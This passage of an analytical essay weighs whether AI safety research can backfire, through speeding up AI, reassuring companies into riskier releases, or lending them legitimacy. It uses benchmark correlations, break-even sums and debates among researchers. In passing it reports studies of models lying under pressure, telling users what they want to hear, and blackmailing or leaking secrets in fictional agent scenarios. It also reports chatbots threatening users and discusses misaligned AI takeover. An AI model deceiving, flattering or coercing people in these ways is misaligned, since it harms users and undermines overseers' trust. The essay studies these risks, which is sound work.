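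Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, threatened and insulted some users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded from this that the next best method didn't produce a product anyone could sell. If the guess was right, RLHF mattered more commercially than Christiano had allowed. But another company's chatbots were popular at the time and seemed to rely mostly on imitation, though they might have used RLHF too.

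Companies came to use RLHF very widely, which fits both accounts, since it suggests that RLHF was valuable and that many people had a reason to develop it. Some evidence also supports the benefits Christiano hoped for. Anthropic says RLHF made possible its later method, Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise itself according to written principles. Nobody knows how much later RLHF would have arrived if safety researchers had not worked on it. Even if it had arrived a few months later, advanced AI might have been delayed by less than that, because companies could have improved their models in other ways in the meantime.

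### How often safety and capability go together

RLHF is only one method, and it may be unusual. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for the same overlap across the tests that researchers use to measure safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the single statistical factor that best explained the differences in the models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. This factor accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

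| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering hard science questions (used to study oversight of AI) | 78% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| Knowing how sure to be (calibration error) | 20% |
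| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety tests tracked capability so closely that a company could raise its score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. Small choices in measurement can matter a great deal. The Brier score, another common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, because it also improves when the model gets more answers right.

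These figures show that capable models do well on many safety tests, but not that safety work makes models more capable, which is what would speed up AI. The companies with the best models may simply spend more on safety too. But someone trying to raise a model's score on a test like TruthfulQA can succeed by making the model more knowledgeable. That may speed up AI while doing little for safety that scale wouldn't have done anyway.

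Later studies support the split but do little to make it clearer. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They asked models for a fact neutrally, then pressured them to contradict it. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety score.

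*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same kind, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias test behaved more like a test of reasoning. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something distinct from capability.

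For AI agents, which act as well as talk, whether more capable models are safer depends on the kind of danger. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety, across 21 models). With 40 models, the correlation with safety weakened to −0.16, so the apparent danger of knowledgeable models may have been partly due to which models they happened to test first.

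*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that most of the safety tests that don't track capability don't track each other either, except for the three on jailbreaks. Safety is therefore not a single quality that researchers could raise by itself, so anyone who wants to avoid speeding up AI has to check each project separately.

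### The break-even sum

Whether a speed-up of hours or days matters depends on what delay is worth. Suppose that each year of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 in a million, because people would use the time to make AI safer. Then:

**break-even speed-up = chance of averting catastrophe ÷ risk removed by a year of delay**

The career with a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe does more harm than good if it brings AI forward by more than 10 ÷ 10,000 of a year, or about nine hours. The running example's 4 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe would correspond to a speed-up of three and a half hours. If 1,100 people have such careers and their effects add up, they cancel all their good work by bringing AI forward by 1.1 years between them.

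| What a year of delay does to the risk | Break-even for one career | Break-even for 1,100 careers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5 percentage points | 1.8 hours | 80 days |
| Lowers it by 1 point | 9 hours | 1.1 years |
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | 3.7 days | 11 years |
| Lowers it by 0.01 points | 37 days | 110 years |
| Leaves it the same | None: speed does no harm | None |
| Raises it by 0.1 points | None: speed helps | None |

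In the last row, a career that hastened AI by nine hours would avert 11 in a million instead of 10.

Nobody has measured how much sooner AI will arrive because of an ordinary safety researcher's work. If Christiano's "few days" means three, somebody with a tenth of his effect would hasten AI by about seven hours, which is uncomfortably close to nine hours, and somebody with a hundredth of it by 43 minutes. Another rough estimate uses the size of the field. If ten people build AI for every one of the 1,100 who work on safety, and a tenth of the safety work helps the builders as much as their own work does, AI advances about 1% faster. Over five years, that means AI arrives 18 days sooner, or 24 minutes for each safety worker.

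So an ordinary career probably stays below the limit if a year of delay is worth a point or less, but a few actions have effects far larger than the average. If a year is worth one point, Christiano's estimate that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks implies a harm of about 190 to 770 in a million. If founding a company brought AI forward by a year, that would cancel the benefit of 1,000 careers. Someone worried about acceleration should therefore think much harder about starting or funding an AI company than about publishing a typical paper.

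### Why delay might not help

The one-point figure is an assumption, and some people think the true value is near zero or negative. Christiano argues that most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. If researchers hold back a useful technique now, companies will underestimate what their systems can do, then catch up abruptly once they find out. The gap between what systems could do and what people have got them to do is called an overhang. Slower growth in spending now may likewise lead to faster growth later, and Christiano would rather have the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since that leaves less room for a sudden jump.

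*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that closing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Few people knew about this for a few years, and once it became widely known, companies trained their models to do it. One reader replied that closing an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway and the better systems don't attract more investment in the meantime. The second condition failed in the most important case, because ChatGPT did attract more investment.

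The effect of a speed-up also depends on which part of the schedule it removes. If the safety field grows in response to AI progress, speeding everything up by a week in 2018 mostly removed a week when hardly anyone was working on safety. Christiano makes this point about ChatGPT, since the alarm it caused also came sooner. If the field instead grows by a fixed number of people each year regardless of AI progress, the lost week comes at the end, when far more people are working on safety and have better systems to study.

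Others worry that slowing AI would let less careful developers get ahead. Astral Codex Ten points out that a campaign to shame AI companies would most slow the ones that respond to shame, and asks, using made-up dates, whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. This is a good argument against slowing only the cautious developers, but a much weaker one against withholding a technique that every developer could use, because publishing it speeds up the careless ones too.

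### Keeping results secret and choosing other topics

The most direct remedy is not to publish. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay critical of such policies, quotes someone involved who later admitted that they had been "overly cautious" and should have shared more. They had feared, without enough evidence, that their way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI.

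Secrecy also slows safety research, since researchers can't build on or correct work they haven't seen, and the people building the most powerful systems can't use it. Suppose publishing a result would reduce the risk from AI by 10 in a million but hasten AI by six hours. Suppose also that sharing it only with a trusted group would preserve half the benefit and cause a tenth of the speed-up.

| What a year of delay is worth | Net benefit if published | Net benefit if shared privately |
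|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.2 in a million | 4.3 in a million |
| 0.1 points | 9.3 in a million | 4.9 in a million |

Secrecy is the better choice in the first row and loses nearly half the benefit in the second.

One reader of the essay described a case in which waiting seems to do little harm. If an idea is true and developers are bound to discover it on the way to advanced AI, a safety researcher can keep thinking about it privately and publish the work that depends on it once someone else has made the idea public. The reader decides case by case and finds this stressful, because they never know whether a decision was right, but still prefers it to a blanket rule.

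A company can also hold back a product. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish research on capabilities, and that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's decision could have delayed the public's first look at such a chatbot by several months at most. Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between it and other public systems had narrowed.

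The other remedy is to choose work with little commercial use. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes two researchers at Convergence Analysis, who suggest that people studying the inner workings of models should consider safer topics or safer parts of their current topic. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who designs a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve, which seem to include honesty under pressure.

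The essay's main objection is that working out how to make a general intelligence safe requires learning something about how to build one, so people who avoid every topic with commercial uses may avoid the most promising ones. Work that no company can profit from also has to rely on donors, and companies have less reason to adopt it. If everyone worried about AI refuses to work at the leading companies, those companies will continue with fewer staff who care whether the systems are safe.

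## Fixes that allow more dangerous systems to be built

Safety work that succeeds can still do harm because of how people respond to it, even if it never speeds up anyone's research. If a technique prevents small accidents, people may keep building until they have a system that causes much larger ones. If it solves the one problem that worried a company's leaders, they may release a system with other problems they never noticed.

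### The climber who asks for chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) give the most general version of this worry in *AI safety*. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks you for chalk. The chalk will help the climber get higher but won't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill, so you should keep the chalk.

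The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly. (A bad failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

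It follows that people shouldn't take safety measures that work like chalk. Most precautions outside AI don't work this way. Sterilising scalpels doesn't lead surgeons to use more dangerous ones, and locking your door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone can believe. They challenge people who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false.

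### Optimism, holism and mitigation

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimist's view that failure isn't certain and that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. Safety also takes precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. AI could help make AI safe, but if safety only keeps pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes be ahead.

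The chance of an eventual failure depends on how quickly the risk falls from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation has a 1% chance of failing badly, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 generations and over 99% after 500. But if the chance starts at 10% and falls tenfold with each generation, the chance that any generation ever fails is only about 11%. The philosophers give good reasons to think such rapid improvement would be hard, but not to rule it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that greater capability may also strengthen safeguards, and that people can make a system safer by limiting who uses it and what it can do.

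Holists, as the philosophers call them, consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town becomes the first target, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues class holism as a challenge to the third premise. In this example, though, the third premise is true and the second is false, because fewer people die overall even though the first attack is larger.

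They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will happen no matter what people do. A superintelligent system might ignore humans, much as humans ignore ants. And if there is some chance that losing the village would lead the town to protect itself, the choice is no longer obvious.

Other holists say that people learn from failures, and that a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. The philosophers answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That doesn't follow if only a serious fall would put an end to climbing. They call this hope somewhat naive, but concede in a footnote that they have no conclusive argument against it.

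Mitigation means reducing the damage a failure does, as a net softens a fall. Cappelen and colleagues think that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that mitigation can also make the timing of failures less predictable. Less predictable timing can increase the average damage. If the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of a failure in year 1 or year 9 gives an average of 41, although the average date is the same.

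Some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock make climbing easier and give a falling climber something to grab, so they could be a great idea even if the climber goes higher as a result. So nobody can use the argument to rule out a safety measure without first checking how much the measure limits the damage.

### How good a fix has to be

A small model shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose an early failure of AI would cost L₁ and a late one would cost L₂, which is larger. Without a safety measure, the early failure happens. There is a probability *c* that it leads people to correct the problem for good, and otherwise the late failure happens too. The safety measure prevents the early failure, and with probability *q* it prevents the late one as well. The expected losses are:

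*without the measure: L₁ + (1 − c) × L₂*

*with the measure: (1 − q) × L₂*

The measure is worth taking when:

**q > c − L₁/L₂**

The table shows how likely a measure must be to prevent failure permanently if the early failure is a tenth as bad as the late one.

| Chance that an early failure leads to lasting correction | Chance of permanent success the measure needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 90% |
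| 50% | More than 40% |
| 30% | More than 20% |
| 10% | Any chance above zero |
| 0% | None: postponing failure is worthwhile anyway |

The original argument corresponds to *q* = 0 and *c* = 1, where a fix never lasts and people always learn enough from an early accident to prevent a later one. Raising *q* relaxes the premise that failure is certain. Lowering *c* relaxes the premise that the world is worse off if the first failure involves a more powerful system, because the late failure may follow the early one anyway. The model keeps the premise that safety measures postpone the first failure.

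If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the late one 8 billion, L₁/L₂ is about one in a million, and the condition is practically *q* > *c*. The decision then depends on whether the fix or the accident is more likely to prevent the catastrophe. The same test applies to mitigation. A measure that can't prevent the late failure but cuts its damage by 25% is worth taking whenever a 25% chance of preventing that failure would be.

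The model can also help explain how a researcher's work could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the work has a 30 in a million chance of being what prevents an early accident, *c* is 30%, and *q* is 50%. If the two are independent, the work averts a catastrophe in 30 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5, cases in a million. It causes a catastrophe in 30 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5, cases in a million, where the accident would have taught a lasting lesson and the fix eventually fails. These are close to the 10 and 4 in the running example, and the net benefit is the same 6 in a million.

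Nobody knows what *c* is, but there are reasons to doubt that it is high. Companies have acted on some warnings and ignored others, and most warnings have not led to lasting correction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts everyone equally. An accident that makes companies more afraid of disaster hardly slows this race, because a disaster hurts a company just as much if a rival causes it. A company that thinks its own system is safer than its rivals' may even speed up. In the model, an accident slows the race only if it leads to new rules, such as making companies liable for the harm they cause or requiring the winner to share its profits.

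### Letting accidents happen

Few philosophers have published replies to the climb argument. Some months after the paper appeared, its University of Hong Kong record still showed no citations in the Scopus database. There has been more debate about a companion paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that accidents could win support for a lasting ban on dangerous AI, so preventing them has a hidden downside.

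Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that it would work, because people who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one might come too late, and the most dangerous systems might behave well until they were too powerful to stop. Sterri and Skjelbred add that it is hard to use an accident to argue for safety if you did nothing to prevent it. In terms of the model, people who withhold a fix may lower *c*, the chance they are relying on.

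Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They want more people to work on using the accidents that do happen to bring about effective policy, which is compatible with also working on fixes.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest relying on anger about lost jobs instead, since mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it. They know of one lasting success, in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that AI becomes harder to give up as its use spreads.

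Another critic, Svarc (2025), argues in *Defending Alignment* that the companion paper never establishes that very powerful AI systems will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries also have conflicting goals, and they don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise, but say that peace between countries depends on each being able to hurt the other, and people may be unable to hurt a far more powerful AI. They don't claim to have proved that alignment will fail, which makes their position easier to defend than the certainty in the climb argument, but also allows that a fix could last.

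### False reassurance

A fix can encourage people to take a risk they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a company values a successful AI system at 10, a catastrophe at −90 and building nothing at 0. It will build the system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If researchers cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the company builds the system, and the risk to everyone rises from zero to 5%. But if the company would have built it even at 15%, the same research reduces the risk by ten percentage points.

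*notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes models in which riskier behaviour offsets some, all or more than all of the benefit of safety work. A reader replied that this happens only if safety concerns are holding developers back a good deal, and that they weren't at the time. Developers now hold back a little, as Anthropic's 14-day waits show, but not nearly enough for the company in the example to be typical. In the LessWrong discussion of the climb argument, an alignment researcher accepted that the criticism applied to their own methods, but noted that people were rushing ahead even without any promising method. If developers will go ahead with or without a safety method, withholding it does little to stop them building more dangerous systems.

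### Problems that leaders can't see

Partial fixes are more worrying when leaders look at only some of the dangers. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and are therefore unlikely to deploy a system until it is solved. A chatbot's willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons is an example. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without solving them.

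Dai argues that solving a legible problem, one that leaders can already see, brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Helping leaders see an illegible problem doesn't have this drawback, and may be almost as good as solving it. Once leaders can see it, researchers should consider moving on to problems that are still illegible. Dai applies this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which concentrates on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason to hold AI back, even though other serious problems remained.

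Hidden problems are hard to illustrate because people tend to dismiss any example as unreal. For this reason, Dai gave no examples at first, but later published a list. One reader suggested the gradual loss of human power to AI as an example. This problem seems obvious to some people, while others don't consider it a problem as long as AI does what its owners want.

The argument depends on whether leaders wait for a visible problem to be solved before they release a system. Suppose a system has a visible problem and a hidden one, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if unsolved at release. Research will solve the visible problem in four years instead of five, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody solves the hidden one. If leaders wait for the visible problem to be solved, the research leads them to release the system a year sooner, which raises the risk from the hidden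 problem from 7.7% to 8.1%. If they would release it after four and a half years regardless, the research removes the visible problem before release and leaves the risk from the hidden one unchanged. The next table also includes a visible problem that is mostly just embarrassing.

| Chance that the visible problem causes a catastrophe | Effect of the research if leaders wait | Effect if they don't wait |
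|---|---|---|
| 10% | Risk rises by 0.4 points | Risk falls by 9.2 points |
| 0.1% | Risk rises by 0.4 points | Risk falls by 0.09 points |

Research on the dangerous problem does more harm than good only if you are at least 96% sure that leaders would wait, while for the embarrassing problem the threshold is 18%. Dai's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that delay a release but aren't very dangerous, such as a chatbot's offensive remarks.

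Several of Dai's readers doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to lead them to go ahead despite even a clear warning. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. That is correct, but it means that the criticism doesn't apply to much of the work on well-known dangers. For instance, one reader thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because of a poor specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If so, improving the document would make the model safer without speeding up its release.

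Legibility also comes in degrees. Working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to make others take it seriously, and repeated failures to solve it could support the case for caution. Visible problems are often easier to study because researchers can reproduce them in experiments. Dai acknowledges a related reply, based on Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve visible problems in today's models before they can solve less visible ones in later models. One reader disagreed about RLHF, saying that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse.

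### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

Good research can also backfire if the wrong companies ignore it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, bases this argument on four premises.

The essay assumes that companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because better models attract more investment and help with research. This makes a small lead likely to grow. The essay also assumes that companies with higher safety standards move more slowly. Tests use computing power, models that fail them have to be retrained, and a company can lose customers by keeping to its principles. The essay's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government named the company a supply chain risk and barred federal contractors from using its products.

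The remaining premises are that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe and that, without strong rules, careful companies will adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones will. Together, the premises imply that research can slow careful companies enough for a reckless one to take the lead.

The essay calls its premise about speed perhaps its weakest, with good reason. Reckless companies may lose time to accidents, and business customers may prefer a safer supplier. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace also shows that a company can adopt costly safeguards and still accelerate, though Anthropic might have accelerated more without them.

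Even if all four premises are true, the result depends on how large the effects are. The next table shows a hypothetical case with one careful company and one reckless company, where the risk depends only on which one leads.

| | Chance that the careful company leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the reckless one leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safety method | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
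| Only the careful company adopts it | 30% | 1% | 10% | 7.3% |
| The reckless company adopts a little of it | 30% | 1% | 8% | 5.9% |
| The law makes both adopt it | 50% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

When only the careful company adopts the method, it halves its own risk but leads less often, so the overall risk rises. This happens whenever its chance of leading falls below about 44%. If the reckless company adopts even a little of the method, the overall risk is slightly lower than before. So a method that is easy enough for a reckless company to use can reduce the overall risk more than a better one that it will refuse.

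Regulation changes the result because every company bears the burden. The essay recommends spending more on lobbying, advocacy and policy work, if possible without cutting research, so that companies face fines for avoiding safety checks. In its best scenario, failed checks slow the whole industry and give researchers more time.

Safety rules can also backfire when they cover only some of the companies involved. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for medical use. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialist, the developer can neglect safety and rely on the specialist to make up for it.

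In a simple case of their model, each unit of safety earns 2, which the firms share equally, and each firm's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2. Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach 1.9. The developer adds nothing, because the specialist will do all the work for a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 1.5 to 1.9, while safety falls from 2 to 1.9. If the law also requires the developer to add 1.2 units, total safety rises to 2.2. Laufer and colleagues find that appropriate standards for both firms can even leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

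### Stopping the climb

The arguments about chalk, hidden problems and uneven adoption all concern safety measures that let development continue. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that the climb paper had missed the central measure safety advocates want, a pause or halt. A pause doesn't help the climber get higher or bring deployment forward while hidden problems remain, and if it binds every company, it doesn't put a reckless one ahead. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, so they could partly accept the objection.

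Dai would also stop AI development first. Stopping is the least radical change, so its consequences are the easiest to predict. Before trying again, people could look patiently for considerations they had missed.

The argument about uneven adoption also applies to a pause unless reckless companies have to obey it. If the careful company in the example stops alone, the reckless one is certain to lead, and the risk rises from 6% to 10%. Development resumes after a temporary pause, so the pause's value depends partly on what people do in the meantime. Safety research is an obvious use of the time, and nobody can use the results to build more dangerous systems while the pause lasts.

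## Safety work that lends AI companies approval

Safety research could do harm by improving an AI company's reputation, even if it doesn't speed up AI development or solve any safety problems. A company seems responsible when it employs well-known safety researchers or lets outside experts inspect its models. That reputation may help it hire talented people, raise money and avoid regulation. Critics argue that safety staff, advisers and evaluators give a company this legitimacy even when their work changes nothing, and that the company then uses the legitimacy to build more dangerous AI.

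The harm depends on how outsiders react. They have to notice the safety work, trust the company more because of it, and then do something that raises the risk, such as dropping a bill that would have made every developer more careful. Suppose that law would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 in a million. A researcher with a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe cancels that benefit by making the law a tenth of a percentage point less likely to pass:

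*break-even drop in the law's chances = chance of averting catastrophe ÷ risk the law would remove*

| Risk the law would remove | Break-even drop for one researcher | Break-even drop for a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.02 points | 2 points |
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 10 points |
| 0.1 points | 1 point | 100 points |

One more researcher seems very unlikely to lower a bill's chance of passing by even a tenth of a percentage point, but a whole department might lower it by several points. If the research is useless, any reduction in the bill's chances is a net loss.

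### The case against taking the job

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum believes that safety research at the leading companies is nearly useless. Engineers in other industries make a machine safe by designing it for a narrow purpose, and the critic thinks nobody can do the same for a system that anyone may use for anything. A company can still make such a system look safe, and the safer it looks, the more freely the public lets the company build. On this view, safety researchers mainly provide reassurance. The critic would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems are for or exposed bad practice, but sees little sign of either.

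Another forum member agreed that the conclusion follows if the research does more for appearances than for safety, but doubted that it does. Methods that couldn't control an arbitrarily powerful AI might still control weaker ones for long enough to get important safety research out of them. Staff who measure dangerous capabilities can also make a company look less safe. Outsiders can rarely tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one, so if good researchers stay away, the company loses their work but keeps most of the reassurance that a safety team gives outsiders. This is a good argument for an unknown researcher, but a weaker one for somebody famous enough to be named in a press release.

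Others defend the jobs for reasons that have little to do with research. Engineers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about it. An employee, unlike an outsider, can leave a written record of objections or blow the whistle. If worried people refuse these jobs, the companies will give them to people who worry less. The critic replied by asking when these employees would resist, if not now. Some people do speak out. Jacob Coxon made public accusations in September 2026, but only after leaving the industry.

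The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known comparison in 2022, on Astral Codex Ten. He likened AI safety to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace are two halves of a "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. Alexander mostly argued against safety advocates breaking with the AI companies. He reasoned that the companies pay for good safety teams and give them the latest models. Future safety researchers will also come largely from today's AI researchers, and a hostile campaign might make those researchers see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because solar panels can be built without Exxon's rigs but some safety research requires the newest models.

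### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is the fullest defence of such a job by someone who takes the objections seriously. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

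He went anyway, because a leading company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing credible evidence of it. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would severely damage its business.

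Joining a harmful organisation usually does harm, because a new employee will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever it already does. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, so the decision to work at Anthropic doesn't depend on Anthropic being good for the world. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and thinks they are right to be there.

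He admits that joining Anthropic signals some approval of the company, since he would have been less comfortable joining some of its competitors. He published his disagreements in an essay to show how far his endorsement goes. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI, and would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. This is about as much as an individual can do. Still, most people who hear that he works at Anthropic will never read the essay, and hiring someone who fears extinction probably does more for a company's credibility than hiring someone who doesn't.

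One reader replied that the essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The reader thought Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the company by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss restraining AI from outside, and answers that a halt only gives people more time, so somebody must also learn how to make AI safe. But he declines to discuss what else he might have done with his career, though the choice to work at Anthropic depends largely on those alternatives.

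The strongest criticism was about money. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in the company. The reader argued that anyone who helps evaluate a model should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would try to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, and he conceded that some risk remained. The criticism is hard to answer because he could take the job and refuse the shares.

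### Who gains if AI advances

Carlsmith already owned shares in other companies that stood to gain from AI, and he is not unusual. A LessWrong writer briefly reviewed the main funders of AI safety and reported financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. The writer added that many safety researchers work or have worked at AI companies and stand to make money if AI advances faster. Some conflicts are personal rather than financial. A researcher who enjoys training models would have to find other work during a pause, and so may be slow to see the case for one.

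A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many colleagues clearly care about preventing a catastrophe, and that people who just wanted to do enjoyable research could do it in plenty of other places. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because sincere people can still rationalize what they do, and their sincerity makes them more reassuring to outsiders.

### Hiring, investors and laws

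Nobody in these debates cites a measurement of how safety staff affect a company's recruitment, funding or treatment by lawmakers. The evidence consists of individual cases and is strongest on hiring. Carlsmith's account shows that a reputation for safety can attract a recruit. 80,000 Hours has also listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. The forum critic complained that some of these jobs were in IT support and product development, and guessed that more than half of the people reading the listings knew little about the companies' past behaviour. 80,000 Hours removed one listing. Nobody knows how many people took such jobs because they thought the company was safe, but a survey of new employees could measure this.

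Safety work may now win less approval from investors than it once did. Concern about safety brought Anthropic much of its early money, and Carlsmith cites some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed to not pushing the frontier. But in May 2024 OpenAI broke up the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, after both its leaders left, and that October it raised $6.6 billion. This suggests that OpenAI didn't need the team to raise money, but a single case can't show that investors ignore safety, since they might have paid even more for a company that had kept the team.

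This work could make new AI laws more or less likely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A government with such a pledge may see less need for a law, though the White House opposed strict regulation anyway. But METR, working inside Anthropic, found that the company's progress had sped up, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this finding led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

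Critics also blame Anthropic for weakening SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Companies with less of a reputation for caution lobbied against the bill too, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's reputation gave its requests extra weight. It would be better evidence if lawmakers said they voted against a bill because the companies had good safety teams. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they describe the same company to two groups, mention outside assessors to only one, and ask both whether they want a law.

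### Warnings of extinction

Another complaint concerns what safety advocates say, wherever they work. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. They argue that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as settled, so the public debates how to align it when people should be asking which systems they want and who should build them. A company can fund research on distant dangers and look responsible while avoiding questions about the harm its products do now.

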